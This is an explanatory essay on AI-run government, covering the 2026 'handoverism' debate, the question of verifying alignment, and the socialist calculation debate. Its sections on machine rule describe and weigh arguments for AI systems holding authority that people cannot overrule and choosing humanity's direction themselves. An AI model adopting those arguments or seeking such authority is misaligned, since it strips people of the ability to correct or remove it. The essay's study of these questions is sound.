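# Would AI govern nations better than people? Efficiency and the correction of errors

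## What AI-run government means and what the dispute is about

AI-run government is any arrangement in which artificial intelligence systems do work that politicians and civil servants now do, such as deciding claims, setting rates, drafting laws or, in the most extreme case, choosing a country's goals. The idea predates the technology. In 1962 the Soviet scientist Alexander Kharkevich proposed a computer network to manage the economy, and between 1971 and 1973 the Chilean government attempted something similar on a smaller scale with Project Cybersyn. Social scientists later adopted the terms "government by algorithm" and "algocracy" for the use of software in fields such as law enforcement, transport and land registration.

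AI systems can now propose, compare and carry out policies, so the dispute has shifted from which paperwork computers should handle to who should hold authority. Some people expect AI systems to run a country better than human politicians and officials do. Others reply that a ruler who makes fewer mistakes can still do more harm if nobody can notice, contest and reverse the ones that remain. Both sides use the terms "AI government" and "efficiency", each of which has several meanings.

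### Four arrangements, from tool to ruler

Housing benefit, which helps low-income tenants pay their rent, is a convenient example. A state that offers it must decide who qualifies, how much rent to cover in each district, and how quickly to reduce the payment as a tenant earns more.

In its most limited role, AI is an official's tool. For example, a caseworker has a system summarise a tenant's file, work out the entitlement under the published rules and draft the letter. The caseworker checks the sum, signs the letter and takes the blame if it is wrong. AI becomes an adviser when it helps to choose the rules. A housing minister might ask how covering a tenth more of the rent would affect evictions and the budget. The system recommends a figure, and the minister accepts or rejects it and defends the choice in parliament.

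Under machine administration, AI systems decide and carry out routine government business, while people set the goals and can dismiss the system. Parliament might decide that low-income tenants should spend no more than a third of their income on rent, and fix a yearly budget. The system would then set the housing benefit rate for each district every month, decide every claim, pay the money and recover overpayments, with no official reviewing individual cases. A court could still strike down a decision, and the minister could replace the system. Under machine rule, AI systems hold final authority over laws, budgets and goals, and no human body can overrule them in practice. The system would decide whether to provide housing benefit at all or spend the money on hospitals instead, and parliament could object but not change the decision.

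An AI system is an administrator rather than a ruler if people can overrule it in practice, however many decisions they leave to it. A system that decides every housing claim in the country is still an administrator if a minister can dismiss it. Its title doesn't change this, even where a government calls its AI system a minister, as Albania's has since 2025. A legal power to overrule the system may be of little use to people who have come to depend on it. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay on planning for advanced AI, separates handing off decisions from handing off trust, and either can happen without the other. A minister who signs every housing rate personally, but has no independent way to tell a sound rate from a bad one, still makes the decisions but has given up the check on them. Another minister might let the system set rates unaided but have auditors recalculate a sample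 each month to check its work.

A handover is a deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI systems. A government, a coalition of governments or humanity as a whole could make one. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* also considers a narrower case, in which an AI company leaves its research, its safety decisions or its dealings with governments to its own models. A country might also come under machine rule without a handover. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Such a country could still hold elections, but its ministers could not judge what the systems proposed, and so could not really refuse it.

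### Three meanings of efficiency

Efficiency, strictly defined, is how much of a stated goal a government achieves for the resources and time it uses. In arguments about AI, people use the word for three separate merits. The first is cheap and fast processing, as when the housing office decides more claims per day at less cost per claim. The second is choosing good means. For example, a government told to keep low-income tenants in their homes finds the mix of rates and rules that prevents the most evictions for the money. The third is choosing good goals, which here means deciding whether the state should try to prevent evictions, hold down spending or help tenants move to where the jobs are. The strict definition covers only the first two, since it takes the goal as given.

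A government can work efficiently towards a bad goal. Suppose an AI system cuts the time a housing office takes to decide a claim from thirty days to one minute, and the cost from £80 of staff time to ten pence. The finance ministry has given the office a single goal, to cut spending on the benefit by a fifth. The system finds that asking tenants for fresh documents every month achieves the cut with the fewest complaints, because tenants who miss a deadline tend to give up rather than appeal. The office meets its target, but thousands of families who qualified for help lose their homes, and the city pays for their hostel rooms out of a different budget. The office's own figures would not show a fault, because the fault is in the goal the ministry set.

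The three merits also call for different kinds of evidence. Processing can be measured by time and cost. Judging a choice of means requires comparing results, preferably between similar districts under different rules. Goals are harder to judge, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the state owes more to a young single tenant or to a family with children, and measuring rents can't settle that disagreement. An AI tool needs to be good only at processing. An adviser or administrator must also choose means well, and a machine ruler would have to choose goals well too, so a good record in the housing office is weak evidence of fitness to rule.

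### How a government corrects a mistake

To correct a government's mistake, somebody must notice it, somebody with authority must admit it, and somebody must reverse it. For example, a formula for housing benefit might misread irregular wages and underpay everyone whose hours change from week to week. People might notice the mistake after the national statistics office publishes figures showing that rent arrears are rising among casual workers, and a newspaper traces the arrears to the formula. Ministers usually admit mistakes only under pressure, such as questions from opposition members in parliament, but a court can declare the formula unlawful whether or not the minister agrees. To reverse the mistake, the ministry must rewrite the formula and repay the tenants. A court can order this, parliament can legislate for it, and if neither acts, voters can elect a government that has promised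 to do it.

Any of the steps can fail while the others work. A ministry may know from its own records that the formula is wrong and keep defending it for years, or it may admit the error and then find that nobody on its staff still understands the software well enough to change it.

Feedback and dissent drive the process. Feedback is information about a policy's effects that reaches those able to change the policy. Dissent is open disagreement with rulers, through votes, courts, the press, protest or refusal. Some feedback needs no dissent, as when a payment system logs that a tenant's rent payment has bounced, but other facts come out only because someone objects, as when an angry tenant goes to a lawyer.

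The time from the start of a harmful policy to its reversal is its correction time, and it matters as much to the total harm as the number of mistakes does. Two imaginary governments might each make mistakes that cost £10 million for every year they last. The careless government makes ten mistakes a year and reverses each after twelve months, so a year's mistakes cost £100 million. The careful government makes only two a year but takes ten years to reverse them, so they cost £200 million. If it took three years, they would cost £60 million, less than the careless government's. This calculation fails in two extreme cases. A catastrophic error is a policy mistake whose harm is too large for years of ordinary gains to offset, and even a quick reversal may come too late to help. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can any longer undo a choice about who rules, or for what ends, so its correction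 time has no limit.

### The "handoverism" dispute and the questions behind it

The argument reached a wider audience in the autumn of 2026 under the name "handoverism". In October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry share this "silent consensus" because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. He urged the audience to reject the consensus, and in November published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

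The writer Ruxandra Teslo explained the term "handoverism" to general readers on 11 November. Teslo (2026) describes it in *Handing over humanity* as the view that humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. The essayist Scott Alexander defends a version of it. Successionists, by contrast, would accept humanity disappearing if something better replaced it. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks at the time, estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supported a handover. Williams (2026) repeats Teslo's estimate in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*.

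The quarrel reached the mainstream press on 25 November, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge the same day, writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or more secure. He also complained, as Castro reported, that the coverage had blurred the difference between AI governing a society and AI completing a particular task from start to finish. The complaint was fair on at least one point. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quoted his 2024 prediction that AI systems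 "will be the leaders" without explaining, as Mills does, that he was talking about university research, with AI in the place of the professor who supervises graduate students. Williams still did not believe the denial and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

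Four positions lie behind the quarrel between companies. Supporters of a handover hold that machine rule would serve people's interests best once AI systems reliably choose better than people do and people are satisfied that the systems share those interests. Critics in the tradition of the economist Friedrich Hayek answer with the knowledge problem, which is that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people and no central authority, human or machine, can gather them. Other critics object that a machine ruler, however clever, would take away people's power to get rid of bad rulers and bad policies, which they think is the chief merit of a good system of government. Supporters of machine administration want AI to do most of the daily work of government while people choose the goals and keep the power to dismiss the system. Someone who thinks a machine could know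 enough to plan an economy may still object that nobody could remove it, and many who insist on the power of removal are happy with machine administration.

Part of this disagreement is about values. Amodei's statement puts self-determination above efficiency, and a person who ranks them that way will refuse machine rule even if it works. Most of the rest turns on questions of fact:

1. Given the same goal, do AI systems choose better policies than officials and politicians, or do they only process cases faster?
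2. Can a central planner with enough computing power obtain the facts it needs, including those that people never write down or have reason to hide?
3. Do countries whose people cannot vote their rulers out grow faster than democracies, and are their worst failures larger or longer?
4. Where software already decides welfare claims and people keep the legal power to overrule it, how long do its mistakes last?
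5. Would a machine ruler learn of its own mistakes if nobody had the power to oppose it, or does reliable feedback depend on dissent?
6. Can anyone establish that an AI system is benevolent before giving it authority? Teslo finds it unclear how people ever could.
7. Is machine administration stable, or does it slide into machine rule? Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, regards the alternatives to a handover that people have proposed as either worse or liable to fall apart, and sees no way out except not building superintelligent AI. Discussion of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* raises a related doubt: if the machines perform well, people may stop paying to maintain the human skill in government that they would need in order to take power back.

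## The case that machines would govern better

### Alexander's defence of a handover

Scott Alexander set out the best-known recent defence of machine rule in *Against Against Handover*, an essay published in October 2026. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Alexander thinks people should keep putting their own interests first, and finds it plausible that aligned AI systems in control would serve those interests best. An aligned system reliably pursues the interests of the people it is meant to serve.

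Government by machine is easiest to accept for someone who sees the state as a provider of services. Most people want clean water at a fair price and don't mind who supplies it. If courts, pensions and defence are services of the same kind, they should be run by whoever provides them best, and a country loses nothing by switching from human to machine providers so long as the service improves. One weakness of this comparison is that the subjects of a machine ruler could not switch again, as a customer usually can.

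Alexander's handover makes sense only if AI is aligned with human values. Successionists, by contrast, consider AI humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong even to align it with those values, according to a definition by the journalist Sigal Samuel that Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres objects that the word "successionism" hides a larger group who want aligned AI so that they can merge with machines or upload their minds, and who expect these altered people to displace the biological species. If Torres is right, "AI that serves humanity" can mean very different things depending on who counts as humanity.

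Alexander offers five versions of a handover, which Parekh places on a scale from present-day human government through "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman" to "God". Kemalism was the modernisation programme that Kemal Atatürk imposed on Turkey from above. Claude is Anthropic's AI model. In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else.

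The fifth version is the most radical, and Teslo reads Alexander as favouring it, though she isn't certain. It applies only if people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. In that case, Alexander writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and he suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. If the machine is wiser than people and wants what is good for them, further instructions would only hold it to their poorer judgement. But the machine would then be choosing goals as well as means, so the argument depends entirely on whether those two conditions hold.

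### Bartlett's argument from human limits

While Alexander starts from what a good enough machine could offer, an older argument by the philosopher and psychologist Steven James Bartlett, *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (2016), starts from human limits. Most people can hold only five to nine unrelated items in mind at once, a limit known as Miller's 7 ± 2 principle. Bartlett asks how such a mind could weigh the economic, religious and political conditions of nearly 200 countries and forecast how a decision will affect them. Each generation also has to relearn what the previous one knew. He points out that the United States tests the competence of its pilots, doctors and school bus drivers but not of its president, and that voters are on average no better qualified than the presidential candidates.

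Bartlett thinks human psychology does as much damage as limited intelligence. People defend the interests of their own group, let emotion overrule reason and overrate their species. They also enjoy politics for the wrong reasons, because it gives them a side to belong to, a contest to watch and the feeling that their opinion counts. He expects people to find these pleasures very hard to give up, even for a better government.

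Bartlett's most interesting claim is that government by AI would learn from mistakes in the way a network of driverless cars could. When a human driver joins a motorway without looking and dies in a collision, almost no other driver learns anything from it, whereas the network could pass the lesson to every vehicle at once. He therefore expects a machine government to have a shorter correction time than a human one.

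That may hold for mistakes like a car crash, where nobody disputes that it happened or that it was bad. A housing benefit formula that underpays casual workers is harder to notice, and there is no lesson to share until someone traces the arrears to the formula. Shared software can also spread a wrong lesson to every housing office on the same day, whereas separate offices that make their own mistakes can at least be compared. Bartlett lists the disappearance of "placard-bearing demonstrators" among the benefits of AI government, but demonstrators are sometimes the people who have noticed the mistake.

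The argument from memory is weaker than it looks, because Miller's limit applies to what a person can recall without notes, and no government runs on one person's unaided memory. Bartlett concedes that presidents rely on expert advice. The fair comparison is between an AI system and a ministry of thousands of people with files, specialists and computers, some of which run AI. Bartlett also assumes, without arguing for it, that human government has a dismal record, and he sets aside the question of what good government is. He is more cautious about the remedy. He expects machines to be introduced gradually, with false starts and mistakes, and allows that people might one day learn to govern themselves well without them.

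### Four failings of human rule, and what AI would do about them

Economists and political scientists have made a more exact case against human rule. They make four arguments: voters know little, politicians plan only as far as the next election, officials can be bribed, and nobody at the top can read more than a small part of the information the state holds. They mostly wrote without AI in mind, so a supporter of machine rule still has to argue that machines would do better.

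In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained voters' ignorance as a reasonable response to their situation, an idea known as rational ignorance. Suppose a voter would be £5,000 better off if the better party won, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election. Finding out which party is better is then worth half a penny to her, but would take her several evenings. So she stays ignorant, as does almost everyone else, although together they would gain enormously from being informed.

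In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that uninformed voters do harm because their errors are systematic. If they chose at random, their votes would roughly cancel out and the informed minority would decide. Caplan compared how economists and the general public answered the same survey questions about the American economy, and found that the public consistently underrated markets and foreign trade, valued jobs for their own sake and was too pessimistic about the economy. He argued that voters can hold comfortable false beliefs with almost no harm to themselves, because one vote almost never changes the result. One objection is that he treats economists' opinions as the truth, although he did adjust for the possibility that economists think as they do because they are richer or more conservative.

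In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argued that citizens have a right not to be ruled by an electorate that ignores the evidence, similar to a defendant's right not to be convicted by a jury that does so. He proposed considering epistocracy, in which people with more political knowledge have more say. Caplan wanted to leave more decisions to markets. Someone who accepts their diagnosis of voters can go further and ask why the knowledgeable rulers should be human.

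Under machine rule, voters' ignorance would matter only when the country decides whether to hand over power and to which system. Judging an AI system is harder than judging a party, and each voter would have just as little reason to study the question. A more modest use of AI is to inform voters, replacing evenings of research with a few minutes' conversation. Voters would still decide elections, though AI can't make them want to ask.

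Elections also encourage politicians to think short-term. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. Politicians who want to stay in office therefore have little reason to spend on preparation. *People Want Economic Change but Have Stopped Trusting Governments to Deliver It* (Pickett, 2026) reports a survey in 17 major economies in which only 31 per cent of people trusted their government to look after most people's interests in the long run, down from nearly 40 per cent two years earlier.

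A ruler that never faces an election has no electoral reason to delay spending until after a flood. But voters are often impatient too, and would rather have money now. An AI system that followed their wishes would also favour the short term. One that overruled them would need a figure for how much a benefit in fifty years is worth compared with one today, and choosing that figure would be one of the largest political decisions in the country. Elected governments already partly address short-term thinking by giving independent central banks control of interest rates, under laws that parliament can repeal.

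AI could reduce corruption because it has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. If software awards contracts and decides claims under published rules, a clerk can no longer take £50 to move a file to the top of the pile. Albania gave its AI minister responsibility for public contracts for this reason. The people able to sell favours would then be those who train the system, write its instructions, supply its data or hold the contract to maintain it. There are far fewer of them, so they are easier to watch, but each could do far more damage. A property company that once had to win over dozens of planning officers might need to influence only one set of instructions.

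AI helps most where officials have too much to read. A housing minister responsible for a million claims can't read the files, or even the complaints. Caseworkers summarise them for managers, managers for directors, and directors for the minister, who may see two pages. Everyone who writes a summary leaves something out, and has a motive to leave out whatever reflects badly on the office. An AI system could read all million files and find that the complaints from warehouse workers describe the same fault. It would still miss the tenant who gave up and never complained. The people who check its conclusions could read no more than before, so the bottleneck would move from making decisions to reviewing them.

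These gains don't all require machine rule. An AI tool can read the files for a minister who keeps all her powers, and software can do the bribable clerk's job while parliament still controls the rules. Giving a machine final authority matters mainly for avoiding the faults of voters and elections. It would do better there because people could not overrule it, which would also make it dangerous if it were wrong.

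### From better at each task to better as a ruler

If an AI system gives better advice than any official, letting politicians reject that advice can seem odd. In *Rule by AI*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) asks why, once people have really solved alignment, we should stop at AI that advises politicians, given their biases and self-interest. A minister who overrules a better adviser will more often make things worse than better. If this happens in every ministry, the human veto appears to waste money and lives every year.

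The argument for letting an AI system govern depends on three premises: that its goals are right, that it has the facts, and that people can verify its superiority before they give it authority. Even successful trials of AI in policy work test little of this, because someone else sets the goal and supplies the facts.

A ruler has to choose between conflicting goals, and a forecast can't determine how many evictions are worth one hospital operation. A supporter of handover can reply that an aligned system would learn people's values and find the balance they would accept on reflection. That may be possible where people broadly agree, but where they don't, the system must favour some over others, and its intelligence doesn't make the people it decides against wrong. Bartlett avoids this problem by setting aside the question of what good government is, and Alexander's fifth version avoids it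 by assuming that the AI is already fully aligned.

The premise about facts is just as demanding. Koenfucius asked Claude what a ruling AI would need, and the first of the four requirements Claude listed was knowledge of every relevant fact, including what people want. Reading fast helps an AI only with facts that somebody has recorded. Many facts about what people want appear nowhere until they face a choice, and some people have good reason to hide what they want from a government that will act on it.

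Verification is the hardest of the three. Alexander's condition is that people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but people can be satisfied and mistaken. The obvious test is a long trial in a subordinate role, but this would only show how the system behaves while people can still dismiss it, which they could not do after a handover. A trial would also provide little evidence about rare disasters. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, twenty years without a catastrophic error would rule out only a risk above about 14 per cent a year, or one catastrophe every seven years. Simulations could supply many more years of experience, but only of the crises their designers had thought of.

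Supporters can fairly answer that nobody verifies human rulers either. Bartlett's complaint about untested presidents has some force, since a country that gives an untested election winner control of nuclear weapons can hardly demand proof that a machine is sound. But the machine needs stronger proof because its appointment would be permanent. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that an AI ruler is sound. If the alternative is ordinary human government, a handover is a good bet only if the harm from an unsound ruler would be less than nineteen times the benefit from a sound one. A bad president can do great harm in four years but then usually leaves, whereas the harm from a permanent AI ruler would have no end date and could easily exceed nineteen times the benefit.

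The case for machine rule is stronger if the alternative is worse than ordinary government. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome. But he thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped, and that benevolent machine rule would be much better than the outcome he feared most, that everyone would die. Someone who believes this, and so no longer sees today's elected government as an option, can support handing power to AI at odds that anyone else would find reckless. Much of the disagreement about a handover therefore depends on whether people can still slow or stop the development of superintelligence, and comparing humans and machines as administrators can't settle that.

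### Who supports a handover, and what the public thinks

Public supporters of a handover hold different views. Alexander welcomes it, if the AI is aligned. According to Parekh, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Parekh also describes Elon Musk, who feared in 2015 that people would end up as AI's pet Labradors, as resigned to a handoff by 2026. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of how a handover might work. Williams calls support for a handover mainstream among effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of whom work at AI companies.

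Others in the industry reject handover, including Amodei and, according to Mowshowitz, the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak. Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who finds it easy to oppose handover in principle but observes that the organisations that commit to AI have been the ones that succeed. This is a prediction about competition, and it could come true even if machines governed badly.

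Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies supports "some version" of handover. According to Parekh, she puts the share higher among people in core roles inside those companies. Her estimate appears to rest on conversations in and around the companies during her first weeks in San Francisco, not on a survey. It suggests that the view is common in those circles, but the figure is only rough. People who talk to a newly arrived writer about the end of human government may not be typical, and "some version" includes both people who want a handover and people who merely see no alternative. Williams uses the same figure but adds no independent evidence for it.

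Better evidence about the American public suggests, by contrast, that most people oppose rule by AI. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 adults about the hopeful futures that AI companies describe. As Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world*, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Although these futures did not involve machines turning on people, 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, and 58 per cent said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

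Other polls are consistent with this, though they asked about AI in general rather than AI as a ruler. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac computer scientist, noted that respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

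Distrust of politicians has not turned most people against democracy. In the survey that Pickett describes, two-thirds still called democracy the best way to govern, although four in ten thought a strong leader would serve their country better. Two-thirds also thought the system was rigged for the rich and powerful. This complaint is mainly about whom governments serve, and a more capable administrator would not resolve it unless people also trusted whoever set its goals.

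Alexander's case for handover depends on people satisfying themselves that the AI is aligned. A supporter could dismiss all these polls as reflecting rational ignorance, since few respondents will have thought about the question for long. But then someone else would have to judge the AI's alignment on the public's behalf, most likely the companies that build the systems.

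## The objection that no planner can know enough

An AI ruler with perfect goals would still need facts. To decide how many flats to build and what to build them from, it would have to know what people want, what every workshop can make, and what else each worker could do and each load of timber could be used for. Since 1920 economists have argued about whether any central authority can know all this. Their debate was about socialism, and so about central planning, in which one authority, rather than markets, decides what an economy produces and who receives it.

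People on both sides often treat three objections to planning as one: the sums are too big to compute, nobody can collect the data, and much of the data does not exist until people choose and compete. Faster computers help with the sums and AI may help to collect the data, but neither obviously helps a planner to get data that does not exist yet.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek on prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a socialist state would choose between methods of production. Suppose a housing ministry can frame a block of flats in steel or in timber. The steel frame takes 40 tonnes of metal and 300 hours of work, and the timber frame takes 90 cubic metres of wood and 500 hours. Engineers can confirm that both frames would stand, but they can't add tonnes, cubic metres and hours together. A private builder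 can compare the two frames by their cost in money, and the price of steel reflects what carmakers and bridge builders would pay for the same metal. Mises argued that if the state owns every mill and forest, there is no real trade in steel or timber to set prices, so the state can't tell which frame wastes less.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that the state could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for timber and tell the managers of state firms to treat it as real. They would have to use the cheapest production method and expand output until another unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price if timber ran out and lower it if stocks piled up. People would still be free to choose what to buy and which jobs to take in ordinary markets.

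Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has all the data needed to make the best use of an economy's resources. He acknowledged that economists had already worked out the mathematical conditions for doing so, but the equations are useful only to someone who has the data. Much of the data is what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A haulier knows that a lorry is coming back half empty on Thursday, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words, like a joiner's feel for damp wood. It also goes out of date. Gogoll (2026) points out in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, when summarising Hayek's argument, that a centre would have to react in time as well as collect the facts.

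Hayek argued that prices let people coordinate without anyone having to gather their knowledge in one place. In his example, the price of tin rises if a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, and thousands of users economise without needing to know which happened. Lange's board would use prices too, but it would learn of a shortage only when reports came in. It would also have to set one price for each category of goods, although many machines are one of a kind.

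A central body can sometimes make decisions even when the knowledge they depend on is spread across many people. In an auction, each bidder knows privately what the item is worth to him, yet a central auctioneer can collect the bids and work out the winner. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) uses this case to distinguish where information sits from where the computing happens. A planner could work the same way if people could express what they know in something like a bid and had good reason to do so honestly.

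### A plan small enough to work out by hand

Suppose the housing ministry has 100 crew-months of building labour and 80 loads of timber for the year. A new flat takes two crew-months and one load, and houses five people. Renovating a derelict flat takes one crew-month and one load, and houses three. If the ministry builds x new flats and renovates y old ones, it wants to maximise 5x + 3y while keeping 2x + y at or below 100 (labour) and x + y at or below 80 (timber). This is called a linear programme because the total to be maximised and the limits are all simple sums.

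On a graph the limits are straight lines, and the possible plans fill a four-sided area between them and the axes. Moving along any edge of that area changes the number of people housed at a steady rate, so no plan can beat the best corner. One corner is to build nothing. The others are:

| Plan | New flats | Renovations | Crew-months used | Timber used | People housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
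| New flats only | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Renovations only | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| Mixture | 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 280 |

The mixture houses the most people, 280. The solution also gives each input a shadow price, which is the value of one more unit of it. With one more crew-month, the best plan becomes 21 new flats and 59 renovations, which house 282 people, so the shadow price of labour is two more people housed. With one more load of timber instead, the best plan is 19 new flats and 62 renovations, which house 281, so the shadow price of timber is one. Valued this way, the 100 crew-months and 80 loads of timber add up to the 280 people housed.

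A manager can use the shadow prices without seeing the rest of the plan. Say she has designed a prefabricated flat that houses four people and takes one crew-month and one and a half loads of timber. The shadow prices show that the same labour and timber would house only 3.5 people if used elsewhere in the plan, so the ministry should start building the flat.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered this in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide its raw material among its machines. He showed that a general method could solve such problems, and that finding the best plan also yields scarcity values like these. If Mises meant that nobody can compare methods of production unless private owners trade the inputs, Kantorovich had found a way to compare them by calculation.

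However, somebody has to choose the weights of five and three. If the minister decides that renovated flats are damp, and counts each as housing only two people, the best plan becomes 50 new flats and no renovations. Thirty loads of timber then lie unused, and the shadow price of timber falls to zero. Kantorovich avoided choosing such weights by maximising the output of a "given assortment", say three renovations for every new flat. But then somebody must choose the assortment, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi observed in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). A national planner cannot use profit as a ready-made target, as a private firm can, because the planner sets the prices used to calculate profit.

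### Are the sums too big?

Shalizi worked out how long a computer would need to plan a whole economy using Kantorovich's approach. With the standard methods, the work grew roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger took about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. A good program in 2012 could handle that many variables in minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. A thousand locations would mean a thousand times as many variables, and the computation would take about a thousand years instead of one second.

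He also ruled out the obvious shortcuts. Calculating only the prices, and letting firms do the rest, is as hard as calculating the plan. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves little time. Dividing the economy into parts and planning each alone would save a lot of time, but the parts all compete for the same workers. A planner that ignored those connections would create something very like separate firms, with the same mismatches between them that socialists criticize in markets.

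Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. In 1989 Pravin Vaidya found a method whose running time has an exponent of about 2.5, and *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (2019), by Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song, lowered it to about 2.37. At that rate Shalizi's one second grows to about five months, though the 2019 method is too cumbersome for practical use.

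The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell had already argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that the calculations were manageable, because almost every product directly uses only a few of the others. A chair, for example, needs wood, glue and screws. If each of 12 million products has a hundred direct inputs, only 1.2 billion of the 144 trillion entries in the planner's table are above zero. The computer starts with the goods that people are to receive, adds the inputs for those goods, then the inputs for those inputs, and so on until the additions become negligible. A few dozen rounds take tens of billions of multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Planning for a thousand locations would take a data centre. This procedure finds a plan whose parts fit together, which is easier than finding the best plan. Still, a government that could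 do it reliably would avoid shortages caused by bad arithmetic.

Fixed costs are harder to plan for. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, so carrying half as many passengers doesn't halve the cost, and the linear programme no longer describes the choice. No general method finds the best plan quickly in such cases. But as Shalizi concedes, fixed costs also undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient, because they encourage monopolies. If the market doesn't find the best plan either, a planner can do better than the market without finding it.

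### What the undecidability result would prove

Some economists hope to show that planning is impossible for any computer, however fast. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can always finish with a correct yes or no. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) translate Mises's theory of human action into formal logic and consider the problem of determining whether any feasible allocation meets a given target. They say this problem is undecidable once the theory includes production, because every computer program then corresponds to an imaginary economy. A planner that could solve it for all economies could therefore solve the halting problem.

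They have not yet published a proof. Their paper proves more basic results, such as diminishing marginal utility, and uses the proof-checking language Lean to show that its axioms are consistent. It leaves undecidability to future research, along with the theory of production on which it depends.

A complete proof would rule out a single algorithm that works for every economy the theory allows, but it would not show that any actual economy is impossible to plan. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, although no method can do this for all programs. A five-year plan covering a limited number of goods and choices has a finite number of options, which a computer could in principle check one by one. In practice that might take longer than the age of the universe, in which case the obstacle is again the amount of computation.

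Undecidability does not favour markets either, because if it were a reason not to plan, it would also be a reason not to trade or delegate. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a trading program will ever make a profit. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (2026) finds the same kind of limit when several observers each see part of a system and combine simple signals by a fixed rule.

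### Can anyone collect the data?

A planner can do every sum correctly and still get a bad plan if the data are false. Suppose the timber yard has 80 loads but reports 60, keeping 20 back in case next year's target is harder to meet. The ministry's computer recommends 40 new flats and 20 renovations, which house 260 people instead of 280, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Random errors are less damaging, because statistical methods can allow for them, but Shalizi knew of no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planner. Even honest records need cleaning. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post on the history of Soviet planning, repeats one researcher's complaint that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent modelling.

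Official categories also leave things out. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that states simplify a society in order to count, tax and manage it, and then mistake the simplified version for the real one. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries treated a forest as a quantity of saleable timber. They cleared the undergrowth and planted spruce in even rows, which were easy to count and at first grew very well. The next generation of trees often grew badly, because the foresters had removed much of what kept the soil healthy and the pests in check but did not appear in their tables. Categories can also change what they measure. France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, a convenient guide to size, so peasants built houses with fewer of them, which damaged their health for generations.

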